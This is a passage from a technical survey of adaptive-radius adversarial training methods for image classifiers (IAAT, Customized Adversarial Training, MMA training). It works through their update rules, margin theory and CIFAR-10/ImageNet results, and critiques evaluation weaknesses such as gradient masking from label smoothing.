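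The images that FAT attacks most weakly are still a concern in current research. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* identifies misclassified and low-confidence images as a main cause of the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy in single-step training. (In that paper, "FAT" stands for fast adversarial training.) A single-step attack has no later steps to cut, so the method varies the radius instead. It also changes the training labels.

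## Storing a radius for each image: Instance Adaptive and Customized Adversarial Training

Instance Adaptive Adversarial Training (IAAT) and Customized Adversarial Training (CAT) store a radius for every training image and revise it each time the image comes up again. The target is roughly the largest radius at which the model still classifies the image correctly, which is just short of the image's margin. FAT, by contrast, keeps no record of an image from one epoch (a full pass through the training set) to the next. It starts every attack afresh and stops soon after the model's current prediction flips.

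### IAAT's three trial radii

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue that standard AT at 8/255 sets the model an impossible task, because the cube around an image of one class can contain images of another. Their example is a CIFAR-10 training image of a bird whose cube contains pictures that look like deer. A model that labels the whole cube "bird" would misclassify them. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* objects to this whole family of methods on the grounds that there is a gap between classes in standard data sets. Both claims can be true, since the objection concerns images in the data sets and the bird example concerns images that could exist, which affect a test score only if they are in the test set.

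IAAT begins with a warm-up that attacks every image at 8/255, for five epochs with ResNet-18 and ten with the larger WRN-32-10. An untrained network guesses at random, so nearly every attack on it succeeds, and without the warm-up the stored radii would shrink before the network had learned anything. After the warm-up, an image with stored radius r goes through these steps once per epoch, where γ is a fixed step:

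1. Attack the image at r + γ. If the model still classifies it correctly, propose r + γ.
2. Otherwise, attack it at r. If the model classifies it correctly, propose r.
3. Otherwise, propose r − γ, without testing it.
4. Move the stored radius a fraction s of the way towards the proposal.
5. If the model classifies the unaltered image correctly, attack it at the new radius and train on the result. If not, train on the unaltered image.

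The fourth step is a smoothing rule:

$$r_{\text{new}} = (1-s)\,r + s\,r_{\text{proposed}}$$

Suppose the stored radius is 8 (in units of 1/255), γ is 1 and s is 0.1. The attacks at 9 and 8 both change the prediction, so the proposal is 7. The new radius is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 7 = 7.9. If both attacks had failed, the new radius would have been 8.1, and if only the attack at 9 had succeeded, it would have stayed at 8.

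Smoothing stops one unusual epoch from changing a radius much, but it also makes the radii slow to adjust. On CIFAR-10, Balaji and colleagues used γ = 1.9 and s = 0.1, so a radius could move by at most 0.19 per epoch. If an image has a margin of 3, its radius needs 27 epochs to fall from 8 to that level. Until then, the model trains on attacks on that image that it cannot withstand, whereas FAT would adjust immediately.

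Images that the model misclassifies before any attack get no adversarial training, as in FAT with τ = 0. Their stored radii also keep falling, because an attack that starts from a wrong prediction nearly always ends with a wrong prediction. When the model learns to classify such an image correctly, adversarial training on it resumes at a reduced radius.

IAAT needs up to three PGD attacks per image, two to choose the radius and one to train on. With ten steps per attack, it needs up to 31 backward passes, compared with 11 in standard AT. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) criticizes this computational load and calls the procedure an exhaustive search. That is an exaggeration, because IAAT tests at most two radii per epoch.

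### Where IAAT's clean accuracy comes from

Balaji and colleagues tested IAAT on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of test images. Robust accuracy is measured under PGD with 1,000 steps, at a radius of 8/255 for CIFAR and 16/255 for ImageNet. The last column is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, which is roughly the share of images that the model classifies correctly without the attack but incorrectly under it.

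| Data set and network | Training | Clean | Under attack | Correct but breakable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Standard AT | 83.20 | 42.36 | 40.84 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | IAAT | 87.26 | 41.16 | 46.10 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Standard AT | 55.11 | 19.91 | 35.20 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | IAAT | 63.90 | 17.11 | 46.79 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Standard AT | 50.99 | 35.82 | 15.17 |
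| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | IAAT | 62.71 | 22.72 | 39.99 |

In all three comparisons, the breakable share grew by more than clean accuracy did. On ImageNet it rose from 15% to 40% of the test set. IAAT therefore gains clean accuracy but loses protection on some images that standard AT could protect at the full test radius. On ImageNet these images make up at least 13% of the test set, since robust accuracy fell by 13.1 points. The ImageNet attacks pushed each image towards one randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier to resist than an attack that can succeed with any wrong class.

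On ImageNet, IAAT had higher robust accuracy than standard AT against weaker attacks (61.52% vs. 50.89% at 4/255, and 54.63% vs. 49.11% at 8/255) but lower robust accuracy at 12/255 (39.90% vs. 44.71%). Two larger networks showed the same reversal, with IAAT 15.2 and 12.6 points behind standard AT at 16/255.

Training with a smaller fixed radius can produce the same pattern. When Balaji and colleagues tested standard AT on CIFAR, training at 2/255 did well against weak attacks and badly against strong ones, and training at 8/255 did the opposite. They controlled for this by training standard AT at every radius from 1/255 to 8/255, and IAAT was above the resulting trade-off curve in their plots. On ImageNet their only baseline was trained at 16/255, so the gain there may come from training at smaller radii, regardless of which images received them.

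On CIFAR-10 with WRN-32-10, IAAT raised clean accuracy from 86.85% to 91.34% (another table in the paper gives 90.67%) and accuracy under PGD-1000 from 44.84% to 46.54%. But accuracy fell from 62.77% to 58.20% under transfer attacks, which Balaji and colleagues built on a separately trained copy of each model.

The warm-up is short but has a large effect on these results. On CIFAR-100, WRN-32-10 reached 68.80% clean accuracy and 24.36% under PGD-1000 with a warm-up of ten epochs out of 110. Without the warm-up, it reached 75.48% and 13.71%. The stored radii change so slowly that their starting values affect much of the training, so changing the length of the warm-up is another way to trade robustness for clean accuracy.

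The baselines are also weak. Balaji and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and do not mention early stopping, as their paper came out before the work on robust overfitting. Their standard AT model has 42.36% accuracy under PGD-1000, whereas the baseline of Pang and colleagues reached 48.51% under AutoAttack, a harder test.

Overfitting may also explain why IAAT's larger radii did not make ResNet-18 more robust at 8/255 on CIFAR than standard AT did. The stored radii averaged about 11/255 by the end of training, so IAAT allowed a stronger attack on the average image than standard AT does. But IAAT measures these radii on training images, where a network keeps improving even during robust overfitting. As the network memorizes those images, their radii grow, whether or not similar test images become harder to attack.

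The radii also vary widely around their average, from below 8/255 to far above it. Balaji and colleagues report that the images with small radii are often ambiguous to people too. They support this with selected pictures and give no results by class, so it is unclear whether the weakly attacked images come mostly from a few hard classes.

### CAT's growing radius

From here on, CAT means only Customized Adversarial Training. In the FAT paper, Zhang and colleagues use the same initials for Curriculum Adversarial Training, a method by Cai and colleagues that applies one schedule to the whole training set. That method starts with unaltered images and adds a PGD step whenever accuracy on held-out images has not improved for ten epochs, while the radius stays the same for every image. Later batches mix attacks with different numbers of steps, but the method does not match them to individual images.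 Its reported robustness also depended on rounding every colour value to one of 16 levels at test time. Without the rounding, the best CIFAR-10 result fell from 69.27% to 1.20%.

CAT starts every image at a radius of zero, whereas IAAT starts at the full radius and then adjusts it up or down. Each time an image comes up in training, Cheng and colleagues attack it at its stored radius plus a step η. If the attack fails, the stored radius grows by η; otherwise it stays the same. The model trains on the result of this attack, so choosing the radius requires no extra attack, and CAT takes about as long as standard AT.

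Customized Adversarial Training sets η to 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3/255, and caps the stored radius at 8/255. An image that resists every attack reaches this cap on its seventh visit. The printed algorithm applies the cap to the stored radius only after the attack, so later attacks on such an image use a radius of 9.3/255, slightly larger than in standard AT. An image whose stored radius is still zero is attacked at 1.3/255 even if the model already misclassifies it, whereas IAAT would leave it unaltered.

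Under this rule a radius can never shrink. An image that resists an attack early in training keeps the larger radius even if the decision boundary later moves closer to it. Cheng and colleagues changed the rule in the version of CAT they published in 2022 at IJCAI, an AI conference. In that version, a successful attack resets the stored radius to zero, and the radius has to grow again.

The table below gives the stored radius, in units of 1/255, for two imaginary images, an easy one with a margin of 12/255 and an ambiguous one with a margin of 3/255. It uses each paper's CIFAR-10 settings. For simplicity, the margins stay constant and the attack always succeeds when its radius reaches the margin. Epochs count from the end of the warm-up for IAAT and from the start of training for CAT. CAT's two rules give the easy image the same radii.

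| Epochs | IAAT, easy | IAAT, ambiguous | CAT, easy | CAT 2020, ambiguous | CAT 2022, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 7 | 9.3 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 10.3 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 0 |

IAAT and the 2020 version of CAT end with similar radii for the ambiguous image, but IAAT approaches from above and CAT from below. For most of those 30 epochs, IAAT attacks the image too hard by its own standard. For the easy image, IAAT's radius passes 8/255 and stops at 10.3, because a further increase would require the image to survive an attack at 12.2. CAT stops at its limit. The 2022 version never reaches a stable radius for the ambiguous image, attacking it at about 1.3, 2.6 and 3.8 in turn.

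Once IAAT has settled, it attacks the ambiguous image at 2.9, just inside the margin, so it trains on an altered image that the model still classifies correctly. The 2020 version of CAT attacks the same image at 3.8 and trains on an altered image that has just crossed the boundary, much as FAT does.

Cheng and colleagues describe IAAT as the special case of CAT without label smoothing. This is true of the general objective, which attacks each image within its own radius, but the procedures also differ in their starting point, their upper limit, which way a radius can change, and how they treat misclassified images.

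Later methods set the radii without updating them through trial attacks. In *One Size Does NOT Fit All*, Yang and Xu (2022) use a separate network, given only ordinary training, to help set the size of each image's cube. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* sets the radius with a predefined weighting function, without extra computation, and gives larger radii to images that are already robust.

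### Labels that soften as the radius grows

CAT also changes the labels. An ordinary training label puts all the probability on the correct class. Label smoothing moves some of it to the other classes, which discourages the model from making extremely confident predictions. CAT smooths more when the radius is larger:

$$\tilde{y}_i = (1 - c\,\epsilon_i)\,y_i + c\,\epsilon_i\,u, \qquad u \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\mathbf{1})$$

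Here y is the ordinary label, ε is the image's stored radius on a scale from 0 to 1, and c is a constant that Cheng and colleagues set to 10. The vector u is a random set of class probabilities, with every possible set equally likely. On average, it gives each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes a probability of 0.1.

For the easy image, with a radius of 8/255, cε is 0.31. The correct class gets 0.69 directly and an average of 0.03 from the random part, for a total of about 0.72. For the ambiguous image, with a radius of 2.6/255, cε is 0.10 and the correct class gets a total of about 0.91. An image with a radius of zero keeps its ordinary label.

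The algorithm printed in the 2020 paper multiplies the random part by 1 − cε instead of cε, as in this equation's first term. The label of an image with a radius of zero would then add up to two and contain as much noise as signal. This must be a misprint, because it reverses the stated purpose and the 2022 version of the algorithm agrees with the equation.

Cheng and colleagues justify the soft labels with an image that an attack has moved exactly onto the boundary between two classes. A perfect model should give each class a probability of one half there, yet standard AT trains the model to be fully confident in the original class. This is a good argument for soft labels near the boundary, but it does not lead to their equation. If every stored radius matched the image's margin, every attack would end at the boundary, and every label should be equally soft. In practice, the easy image gets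 the softest label even though the attack leaves it well inside its own class, while the ambiguous image, which the attack moves across the boundary, gets one of the hardest. The equation also spreads probability over all ten classes at random, although by their argument it should go to the class on the other side of the boundary.

They also support CAT with a bound on the error of a classifier that makes no mistakes on its n training images:

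$$\Pr[f(X) \neq Y] \;\lesssim\; C\,(\log n)^2 \sqrt{A/n} \;+\; \zeta$$

(The paper prints "=" where the left-hand side needs "≠".) C measures the complexity of the model, ζ is a small remainder, and A is the average of 1/m over the training images. For each image, m is what Cheng and colleagues call the bilateral margin, the smallest combined change to the image and to the model's output that alters the prediction. Images with small margins contribute most to A. Two images with margins of 14 and 2 have the same mean margin as two images with margins of 8, but their average 1/m is 0.286 rather than 0.125.

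Cheng and colleagues infer that a large uniform radius is harmful because training fails on the few images nearest the boundary. But CAT uses its weakest attacks on those images. The bound favours CAT only if weak attacks widen their margins more than strong ones do, and the theorem does not address whether they do. The bound also applies only to the error on unaltered images, not the error under attack.

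Customized Adversarial Training (CAT) compares the complexity term across networks by multiplying together the sizes of the weights in each layer. For networks trained with fixed radii of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, this product was 2.54, 3.53 and 1.39 times as large as CAT's. CAT has the lowest value, but the other values don't rise or fall steadily with the radius, and the closest to CAT's comes from the network trained at 0.03, which is nearly the usual 8/255.

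### The claim of 73% and 71%

Cheng and colleagues claim in their introduction that CAT, with a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, reaches 73% robust accuracy under PGD and 71% under the C&W attack at 8/255, compared with 58.6% and 56.8% for the best earlier results. They say clean accuracy falls only from 95.93% to 93.48%. Their table shows that the CAT figures come from two different models.

| Version of CAT | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
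|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 93.48 | 73.38 | 61.88 |
| Mixed loss | 89.61 | 73.16 | 71.67 |

The 93.48% clean accuracy and the 71.67% accuracy under C&W come from different models. The first model has 61.88% accuracy under C&W, and the second has 89.61% clean accuracy. The 2022 paper drops the first model's row from its table but repeats the 93.48% claim in its introduction.

The mixed loss combines cross-entropy with the difference in scores that the C&W attack increases. Because the second model trained on this difference, part of its ten-point advantage under C&W may be specific to that attack.

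The comparison figures also need care. Cheng and colleagues list 56.8% under C&W as the best earlier result, in their table's row for IAAT, but Balaji and colleagues report no C&W test. The same table lists Bilateral Adversarial Training, a 2019 method that alters labels as well as images, at 57.5% under PGD. RobustBench lists a model from that method at 29.35% under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy is slightly different, so it may not be the same model.

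RobustBench had no entry for IAAT or CAT in April 2026. The leading CIFAR-10 model it listed then had 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and used a much larger network and 300 million synthetic training images. Coming close to that figure in 2020 with only CIFAR-10 data would have been an extraordinary advance, so the claim needs stronger evidence than PGD results.

In the 2022 results on VGG-16, an older image network, PGD and C&W with 100 steps each gave nearly the same robust accuracy for standard AT (36.36% and 37.89%) and TRADES (38.81% and 39.49%), but very different accuracies for CAT (75.54% and 51.81%). The PGD figure therefore overstates CAT's robustness on this network by at least 23.7 points. DeepFool, an older attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, was weaker than PGD against standard AT and TRADES but stronger against CAT, which suggests that PGD is failing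 against CAT in particular.

Cheng and colleagues checked for such a failure by running PGD for 1,000 steps with 20 random restarts, which lowered CAT's accuracy only to 75.17%. But more steps do not help if following the loss takes PGD in the wrong direction. They also tried transfer attacks, using images that fooled ordinarily trained networks. CAT did best, with 88.66% on the Wide ResNet, but standard AT reached 85.84%, only about 1.5 points below its clean accuracy. Such images barely lower the accuracy of any adversarially trained network, so this test cannot rule out a hidden weakness.

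### What each part of CAT contributes

Cheng and colleagues also trained VGG-16 with each part of CAT separately. The 2020 paper shows the results only as a plot, but the 2022 paper gives the numbers.

| Training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 80.32 | 36.63 |
| Standard AT with smoothed labels | 80.25 | 43.0 |
| Adaptive radius only | 87.91 | 38.59 |
| CAT (both parts) | 84.22 | 75.54 |

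Label smoothing alone added 6.4 points under PGD, and the adaptive radius alone added 2.0. Together they added 38.9, about 30 points more than the sum. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the two parts work well together, and they use this to explain CAT's lead over IAAT and over Max-Margin Adversarial Training, which estimates each image's margin directly. But the combination may instead keep PGD from working, and the C&W result on the same network suggests that this accounts for much of the gain. The ablation has no C&W column, which would have shown how much.

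Other research supports the suspicion about the labels. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) concludes from its experiments that the robustness label smoothing produces is neither real nor stable, and that smoothing makes gradient-based attacks settle on poor solutions. In *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022), PGD exposed the weakness of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with single-step attacks. Adding label smoothing made the network appear robust to PGD because the attack stopped working. This effect was much smaller when training used an iterative attack, as CAT does, so these results are a reason for caution about CAT but don't refute it.

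Balaji and colleagues found a similar problem with mixup adversarial training, another method that softens labels. It blends pairs of images and blends their labels to match. On WRN-32-10, increasing the test attack from 10 to 1,000 PGD steps lowered the robust accuracy of mixup adversarial training from 45.01% to 36.44%, while that of IAAT, which uses ordinary labels, fell from 48.53% to 46.54%.

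The row for the adaptive radius alone doesn't have this problem because it uses ordinary labels. Clean accuracy rises by 7.6 points there, and accuracy under PGD rises slightly. This is close to IAAT's result on the WRN-32-10 network, and both results come from comparisons with a weak baseline. Adding the smoothed labels then lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points and increased measured robustness, but only tests with stronger attacks can confirm that increase.

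## Max-Margin Adversarial Training: attacking each image up to the decision boundary

Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training measures an image's margin again each time the image comes up, whereas IAAT and CAT approach the margin through small changes to a stored radius. MMA then trains on the point where the attack meets the decision boundary. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *MMA Training* because they considered any fixed radius arbitrary.

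### The objective

Ding and colleagues write an image's margin as:

$$d_\theta(x,y) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_\theta(x+\delta) \neq y$$

Here δ is the change to the image, and its size is the largest change to any colour value. The smallest change that makes the model err, δ\*, is the "shortest successful perturbation". An image that the model already misclassifies has a margin of zero. Training then solves

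$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i \in S^+} \max\{0,\ d_{\max} - d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\} \;+\; w \sum_{j \in S^-} L(\theta, x_j, y_j)$$

S⁺ contains the images that the model currently classifies correctly, S⁻ contains the others, L is the ordinary classification loss, and w is a weight. The first sum is a hinge, so an image's term shrinks steadily as its margin grows and is zero once the margin reaches d_max. If d_max is 12 (in units of 1/255), images with margins of 3, 10 and 15 contribute 9, 2 and 0. Widening either of the first two margins by 1 lowers the sum by 1, so the objective gives no priority to the more vulnerable image. A misclassified image contributes only the loss on its unaltered version, so it gets no adversarial training, as in IAAT and in FAT with τ = 0.

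### Why lowering the loss at the boundary widens the margin

The margin is hard to maximise directly because it is the solution of a minimisation whose constraint changes with the model's parameters. According to Theorem 2.1 of the MMA paper, gradient descent on the C&W attack's loss at x + δ\*, with a suitable step size, also increases the margin. This loss is a difference in scores that is negative for a correct prediction and zero on the boundary.

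Suppose an attack can move an image in only one direction, and the loss at distance δ is 0.5δ − 2. The loss reaches zero at the decision boundary, δ = 4, so the margin is 4. An update that lowers the loss by 0.5 at every distance gives 0.5δ − 2.5. The model now classifies the old boundary point correctly, and the margin is 5. If the loss rose more steeply, as 2δ − 8, the margin would also start at 4, but the same drop in loss would widen it only to 4.25.

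Proposition 2.1 gives the general relation for smooth functions:

$$\nabla_\theta d_\theta(x,y) = -\,C\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y), \qquad C = \frac{\big\langle \partial\|\delta^*\|/\partial\delta,\ \partial L/\partial\delta \big\rangle}{\|\partial L/\partial\delta\|_2^2}$$

In one dimension C is one divided by the slope, which is 2 for the first line and 0.5 for the second. Multiplying by the drop of 0.5 gives the two gains above, 1 and 0.25. (The printed proposition lacks the minus sign, but the first-order condition in its proof implies one, and without it lowering the loss would shrink the margin.)

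The proposition assumes that δ\* is unique. If a second boundary point lies equally near in another direction, correcting the first leaves the margin unchanged. The proposition also assumes smoothness, which most image networks and the largest-change measure of distance lack. Without smoothness, Ding and colleagues prove only that some change to the parameters both lowers the loss at δ\* and increases the margin. Both results treat one image at a time, but each update changes parameters that all images share.

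Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, object that MMA treats C as a constant. This affects only the step length for a single image, but in a batch it changes how much each image counts. The image with the flatter line should have four times the weight of the other, but MMA weights them equally. MMA therefore doesn't quite follow the gradient of its own objective.

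In practice, Ding and colleagues found the gradients of the score difference unstable, because a different wrong class can suddenly take the lead. They replaced it with a smooth version that combines the scores of all the wrong classes:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = \log \sum_{j \neq y} e^{f_j(x)} - f_y(x)$$

This loss is zero exactly where the correct class has a probability of one half. An image at this soft boundary can still be classified correctly, as when the model gives a cat image 0.5 for "cat" and no more than 0.2 for any other class. The soft boundary therefore lies on or inside the true one, and many of the altered images in MMA are still correctly classified. The gradient of cross-entropy points in the same direction as that of the soft loss, so MMA uses cross-entropy to update the model.

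### What a fixed radius does to the margin

Ding and colleagues use the same reasoning to reinterpret standard AT. If the radius equals an image's margin, an update that lowers the worst loss within the radius widens the margin. Standard AT maximises a lower bound on the margin if the radius is smaller than the margin, and an upper bound if the radius is larger.

With the line 0.5δ − 2, the loss at radius 2 is −1. The loss has to pass −1 before it reaches zero, so the distance at which it reaches −1 is a lower bound on the margin. Training at radius 2 increases this bound. At radius 8 the loss is 2, which it reaches only beyond the boundary. Training there increases an upper bound on the margin, but the margin itself can grow or shrink. The table shows some possible updates, all starting from a margin of 4.

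| Training radius | New loss | Loss at the radius, before and after | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5δ − 2.5 | 0 → −0.5 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.5δ − 2.5 | 2 → 1.5 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.25δ − 0.5 | 2 → 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2δ − 5.2 | −1 → −1.2 | 2.6 |

Ding and colleagues worry about the case in the third row, where training improves its objective even though the margin halves. The last row shows that a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the margin grows either, only that it doesn't fall below the training radius.

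Measurements by Xu and colleagues support the concern. They ran one step of standard AT at 8/255 on a batch of CIFAR-10 images in two partly trained ResNet-18 networks, then calculated whether the boundary moved toward or away from each correctly classified image. Among images with margins below 8/255, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% in one network and 29.4% in the other, even though the update used those images. Some of this conflict probably comes from the shared parameters. Xu and colleagues did not run the same test on MMA.

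The theory also predicts that a large radius will fail early in training, when most margins are near zero, and that raising it gradually will help. When Ding and colleagues trained with a radius of 24/255 from the start, clean accuracy was 10.90%, about the same as guessing. Raising the radius from zero to 24/255 over 50 epochs gave 58.36% clean accuracy and 41.13% robust accuracy at 8/255. With a final radius of 8/255, raising the radius gradually made almost no difference, which agrees with what Pang and colleagues found.

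### Searching for the boundary

No practical method finds δ\* exactly for a deep network. MMA approximates it with a PGD attack followed by a bisection, a search that repeatedly halves an interval:

1. Run ten PGD steps at the margin stored for the image in the previous epoch.
2. If the attack fails, search further out along the same direction, up to 1.05 times d_max. If it succeeds, search between the original image and the attacked one.
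3. Halve the interval ten times, each time keeping the half in which the soft loss crosses zero.
4. Store the distance found. If it is below d_max, train on the image at that point.

Suppose the stored margin is 8 and the attack succeeds. The model classifies the image correctly at 4, so the boundary lies between 4 and 8. It misclassifies the image at 6 but not at 5, which narrows the range to between 5 and 6. After ten halvings the interval is less than 0.01 wide. If the search ends at 5.3, that is the image's attack strength for this epoch and the starting radius for the next. With the CIFAR-10 settings of Balaji and colleagues, an IAAT radius would take 15 epochs to fall from 8 to 5.3. The bisection also takes little compute, since it uses only the model's outputs, not gradients.

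The method's weakness is that bisection finds where the boundary crosses only one line. The boundary may be nearer in another direction, so the search can overestimate the distance, and the model then trains on an image that is altered more than necessary.

Ding and colleagues also found that models trained on boundary images alone had a very flat loss around each image, which made it harder for PGD to find a good direction. They therefore gave the unaltered image one third of the weight in the loss and the boundary image two thirds. With d_max at 32/255, this lowered clean accuracy from 86.11% to 84.36% and raised average robust accuracy from 21.14% to 22.51%. They explain that clean accuracy fell despite the added weight on unaltered images because a steeper loss makes the training attacks stronger.

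### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiment used WRN-28-4, a fairly small Wide ResNet. Ding and colleagues held out 5,000 training images and kept the checkpoint with the largest average margin on them. They tested every model at eight radii from 4/255 to 32/255, with ten randomly started PGD attacks of 100 steps each. They also tested each model on the images that these attacks had produced for the other 31 models in the comparison. An image counted as robust only if all 320 attacks failed.

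In the table, the number after MMA is d_max in units of 1/255. The last column averages clean accuracy and robust accuracy at all eight radii, including three not shown.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT, 8/255 | 85.14 | 67.73 | 46.47 | 26.63 | 12.33 | 1.56 | 27.27 |
| Standard AT, 12/255 | 77.86 | 63.88 | 48.22 | 32.13 | 18.67 | 4.05 | 28.51 |
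| Standard AT, 16/255 | 68.86 | 57.99 | 46.09 | 33.64 | 22.73 | 7.01 | 28.28 |
| MMA-12 | 88.59 | 67.96 | 43.42 | 24.07 | 11.45 | 1.43 | 26.87 |
| MMA-20 | 86.56 | 66.92 | 46.89 | 29.83 | 16.55 | 3.25 | 28.86 |
| MMA-32 | 84.36 | 64.82 | 47.18 | 31.49 | 18.91 | 4.77 | 29.39 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 70.96 | 52.92 | 33.04 | 18.23 | 3.57 | 30.46 |

MMA-32 has a higher average than standard AT at any radius, but it leads the best of them by less than a point. The more useful comparison is with standard AT at 12/255, which has similar robust accuracy from 4/255 upwards but 6.5 points less clean accuracy. MMA is also less sensitive to its main setting. Raising d_max from 12 to 32 lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points, while raising standard AT's fixed radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered it by 16.3. Ding and colleagues also combined five standard AT networks, trained at different radii, by majority vote,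 but the combination averaged 28.10%, below the single MMA-32 network.

MMA-32 shows no clear gain over standard AT at 8/255. It is 0.7 points ahead, but a second MMA-32 network with a different random seed scored 45.95%, 0.5 points behind standard AT. TRADES leads MMA-32 on average and at every radius up to 12/255, and trails slightly from 16/255 onwards. TRADES had the advantage of a larger network, because Ding and colleagues tested the released model.

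Under its own PGD attacks alone, MMA-32 scored 50.20% at 8/255 and 30.01% at 16/255. Adding attacks borrowed from other models lowered those figures by 3.0 and 11.1 points, but lowered the accuracy of standard AT trained at 8/255 by less than 0.1 points at both radii. An attack that uses a model's own gradients should normally be stronger than a borrowed one, so PGD was missing weaknesses in MMA-32 that it didn't miss in standard AT.

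Ding and colleagues doubt that misleading gradients are the cause, because SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, never succeeded where PGD had failed. But they ran SPSA on only 100 images at 8/255, so a gap of three points is about three images. In a later comparison by Xu and colleagues, MMA was much less robust than standard AT under AutoAttack at this radius.

On MNIST, training with a single, gradually rising radius for all images did slightly better than MMA, averaging 94.74% compared with 94.13%. Ding and colleagues suspect that the data set is too easy for individual radii to matter.

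### Why the average margin is a different goal

Most robustness papers report accuracy at a chosen radius. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) examines 22 papers from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 of which gave results for only one radius. An image is robust at a given radius if its margin is larger than that radius (defined formally in *From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore the share of images with margins above 8/255. This is one point on the plot of robust accuracy against radius, which *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls the robustness–perturbation curve.

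The average margin is the area under the whole curve:

$$\mathbb{E}[d_\theta] = \int_0^\infty \Pr[d_\theta > \epsilon]\, d\epsilon$$

A model can have a larger average margin than another and still have fewer images that survive a given attack. Suppose five images each have a margin of 9 under one model, and margins of 2, 2, 7, 16 and 23 under another, in units of 1/255. The second model has the larger average, 10 compared with 9, but only two of its images survive an attack at 8/255, while all five survive under the first. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) describes a similar case with two linear classifiers, where one is more accurate and the other is more robust at larger radii.

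Joining the nine accuracies for each CIFAR-10 model with straight lines gives average margins of roughly 8.1/255 for standard AT at 8/255, 8.8/255 for standard AT at 16/255, 8.9/255 for MMA-32 and 9.3/255 for TRADES. The two standard AT models have almost the same accuracy against attacks of size 8/255, but the one trained at 16/255, which has the larger average margin, misclassifies more than twice as many unaltered images.

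The hinge brings the two goals closer together. With d_max at 12, the margins of 16 and 23 would count as 12, and the second model's average would fall to 7. But the hinge still rewards a margin that grows from 2 to 3 as much as one that grows from 7.5 to 8.5, and only the second change affects accuracy at 8/255. A support-vector machine, a classical margin-based method, avoids this averaging by maximising the smallest margin, an approach that Ding and colleagues left for future work.

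They do claim that MMA serves vulnerable images better, saying that standard AT "gives up" on those with small margins. Their evidence comes from CIFAR-10 models trained with changes measured by Euclidean (straight-line) length across all colour values. Among 500 training images, 37.8% had margins below 0.05 after standard AT at a radius of 2.5, compared with 20.4% after MMA with d_max at 3.0. However, this standard AT model misclassifies about 35% of unaltered test images, and the MMA model about 18%. Misclassified images have a margin of zero, so the difference in clean accuracy could account for nearly all of the gap.

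Another of their tests allows a fairer comparison by estimating the margins of 1,000 test images with a version of the C&W attack that looks for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each image.

| Training | Clean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT, radius 1.0 | 83.8 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.62 | 1.01 |
| Standard AT, radius 2.5 | 65.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 2.10 | 1.19 |
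| MMA, d_max 2.0 | 84.2 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 1.62 | 1.03 |
| MMA, d_max 3.0 | 81.2 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 1.73 | 1.09 |

At about the same clean accuracy, standard AT at radius 1.0 has a slightly larger lower-quartile margin than either MMA model. MMA's advantage in the mean comes from images that already had large margins, which is the opposite of the claim. The model with the largest mean margin misclassifies a third of its images before any attack.

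Xu and colleagues therefore replaced the hinge with a curve that falls fastest at small margins, so widening a small margin lowers the loss more than widening a large one by the same amount. The difference is mild at their CIFAR-10 settings, where the slope at a margin of 16/255 is still 83% of the slope at zero.

### How MMA differs from FAT

FAT and MMA both weaken the attack on images near the boundary, but they differ most on easy images. In FAT, Zhang and colleagues project every step back into one fixed radius, so no image gets a stronger attack than in standard AT at that radius. MMA extends the attack to the boundary, up to a distance of d_max. The table compares the idealised treatment of four images, with distances in units of 1/255 and PGD steps of 2.

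| Image | Standard AT at 8 | FAT at 8, τ = 0 | MMA-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already misclassified | Full attack at 8 | Unaltered | Unaltered |
| Margin 3 | Full attack at 8 | Stops at 4, just past the boundary | Boundary image at 3 |
| Margin 12 | Full attack at 8 | Full attack at 8 | Boundary image at 12 |
| Margin 25 | Full attack at 8 | Full attack at 8 | Unaltered |

In the experiments of Ding and colleagues, raising d_max from 12 to 20 increased accuracy under the usual test attack of 8/255 by 3.5 points. Widening an image's margin beyond 12 cannot directly raise this accuracy, because the image already withstands the attack. The gain may arise because networks usually have larger margins on training images than on test images, so a training margin of 12 may correspond to a test margin of less than 8.

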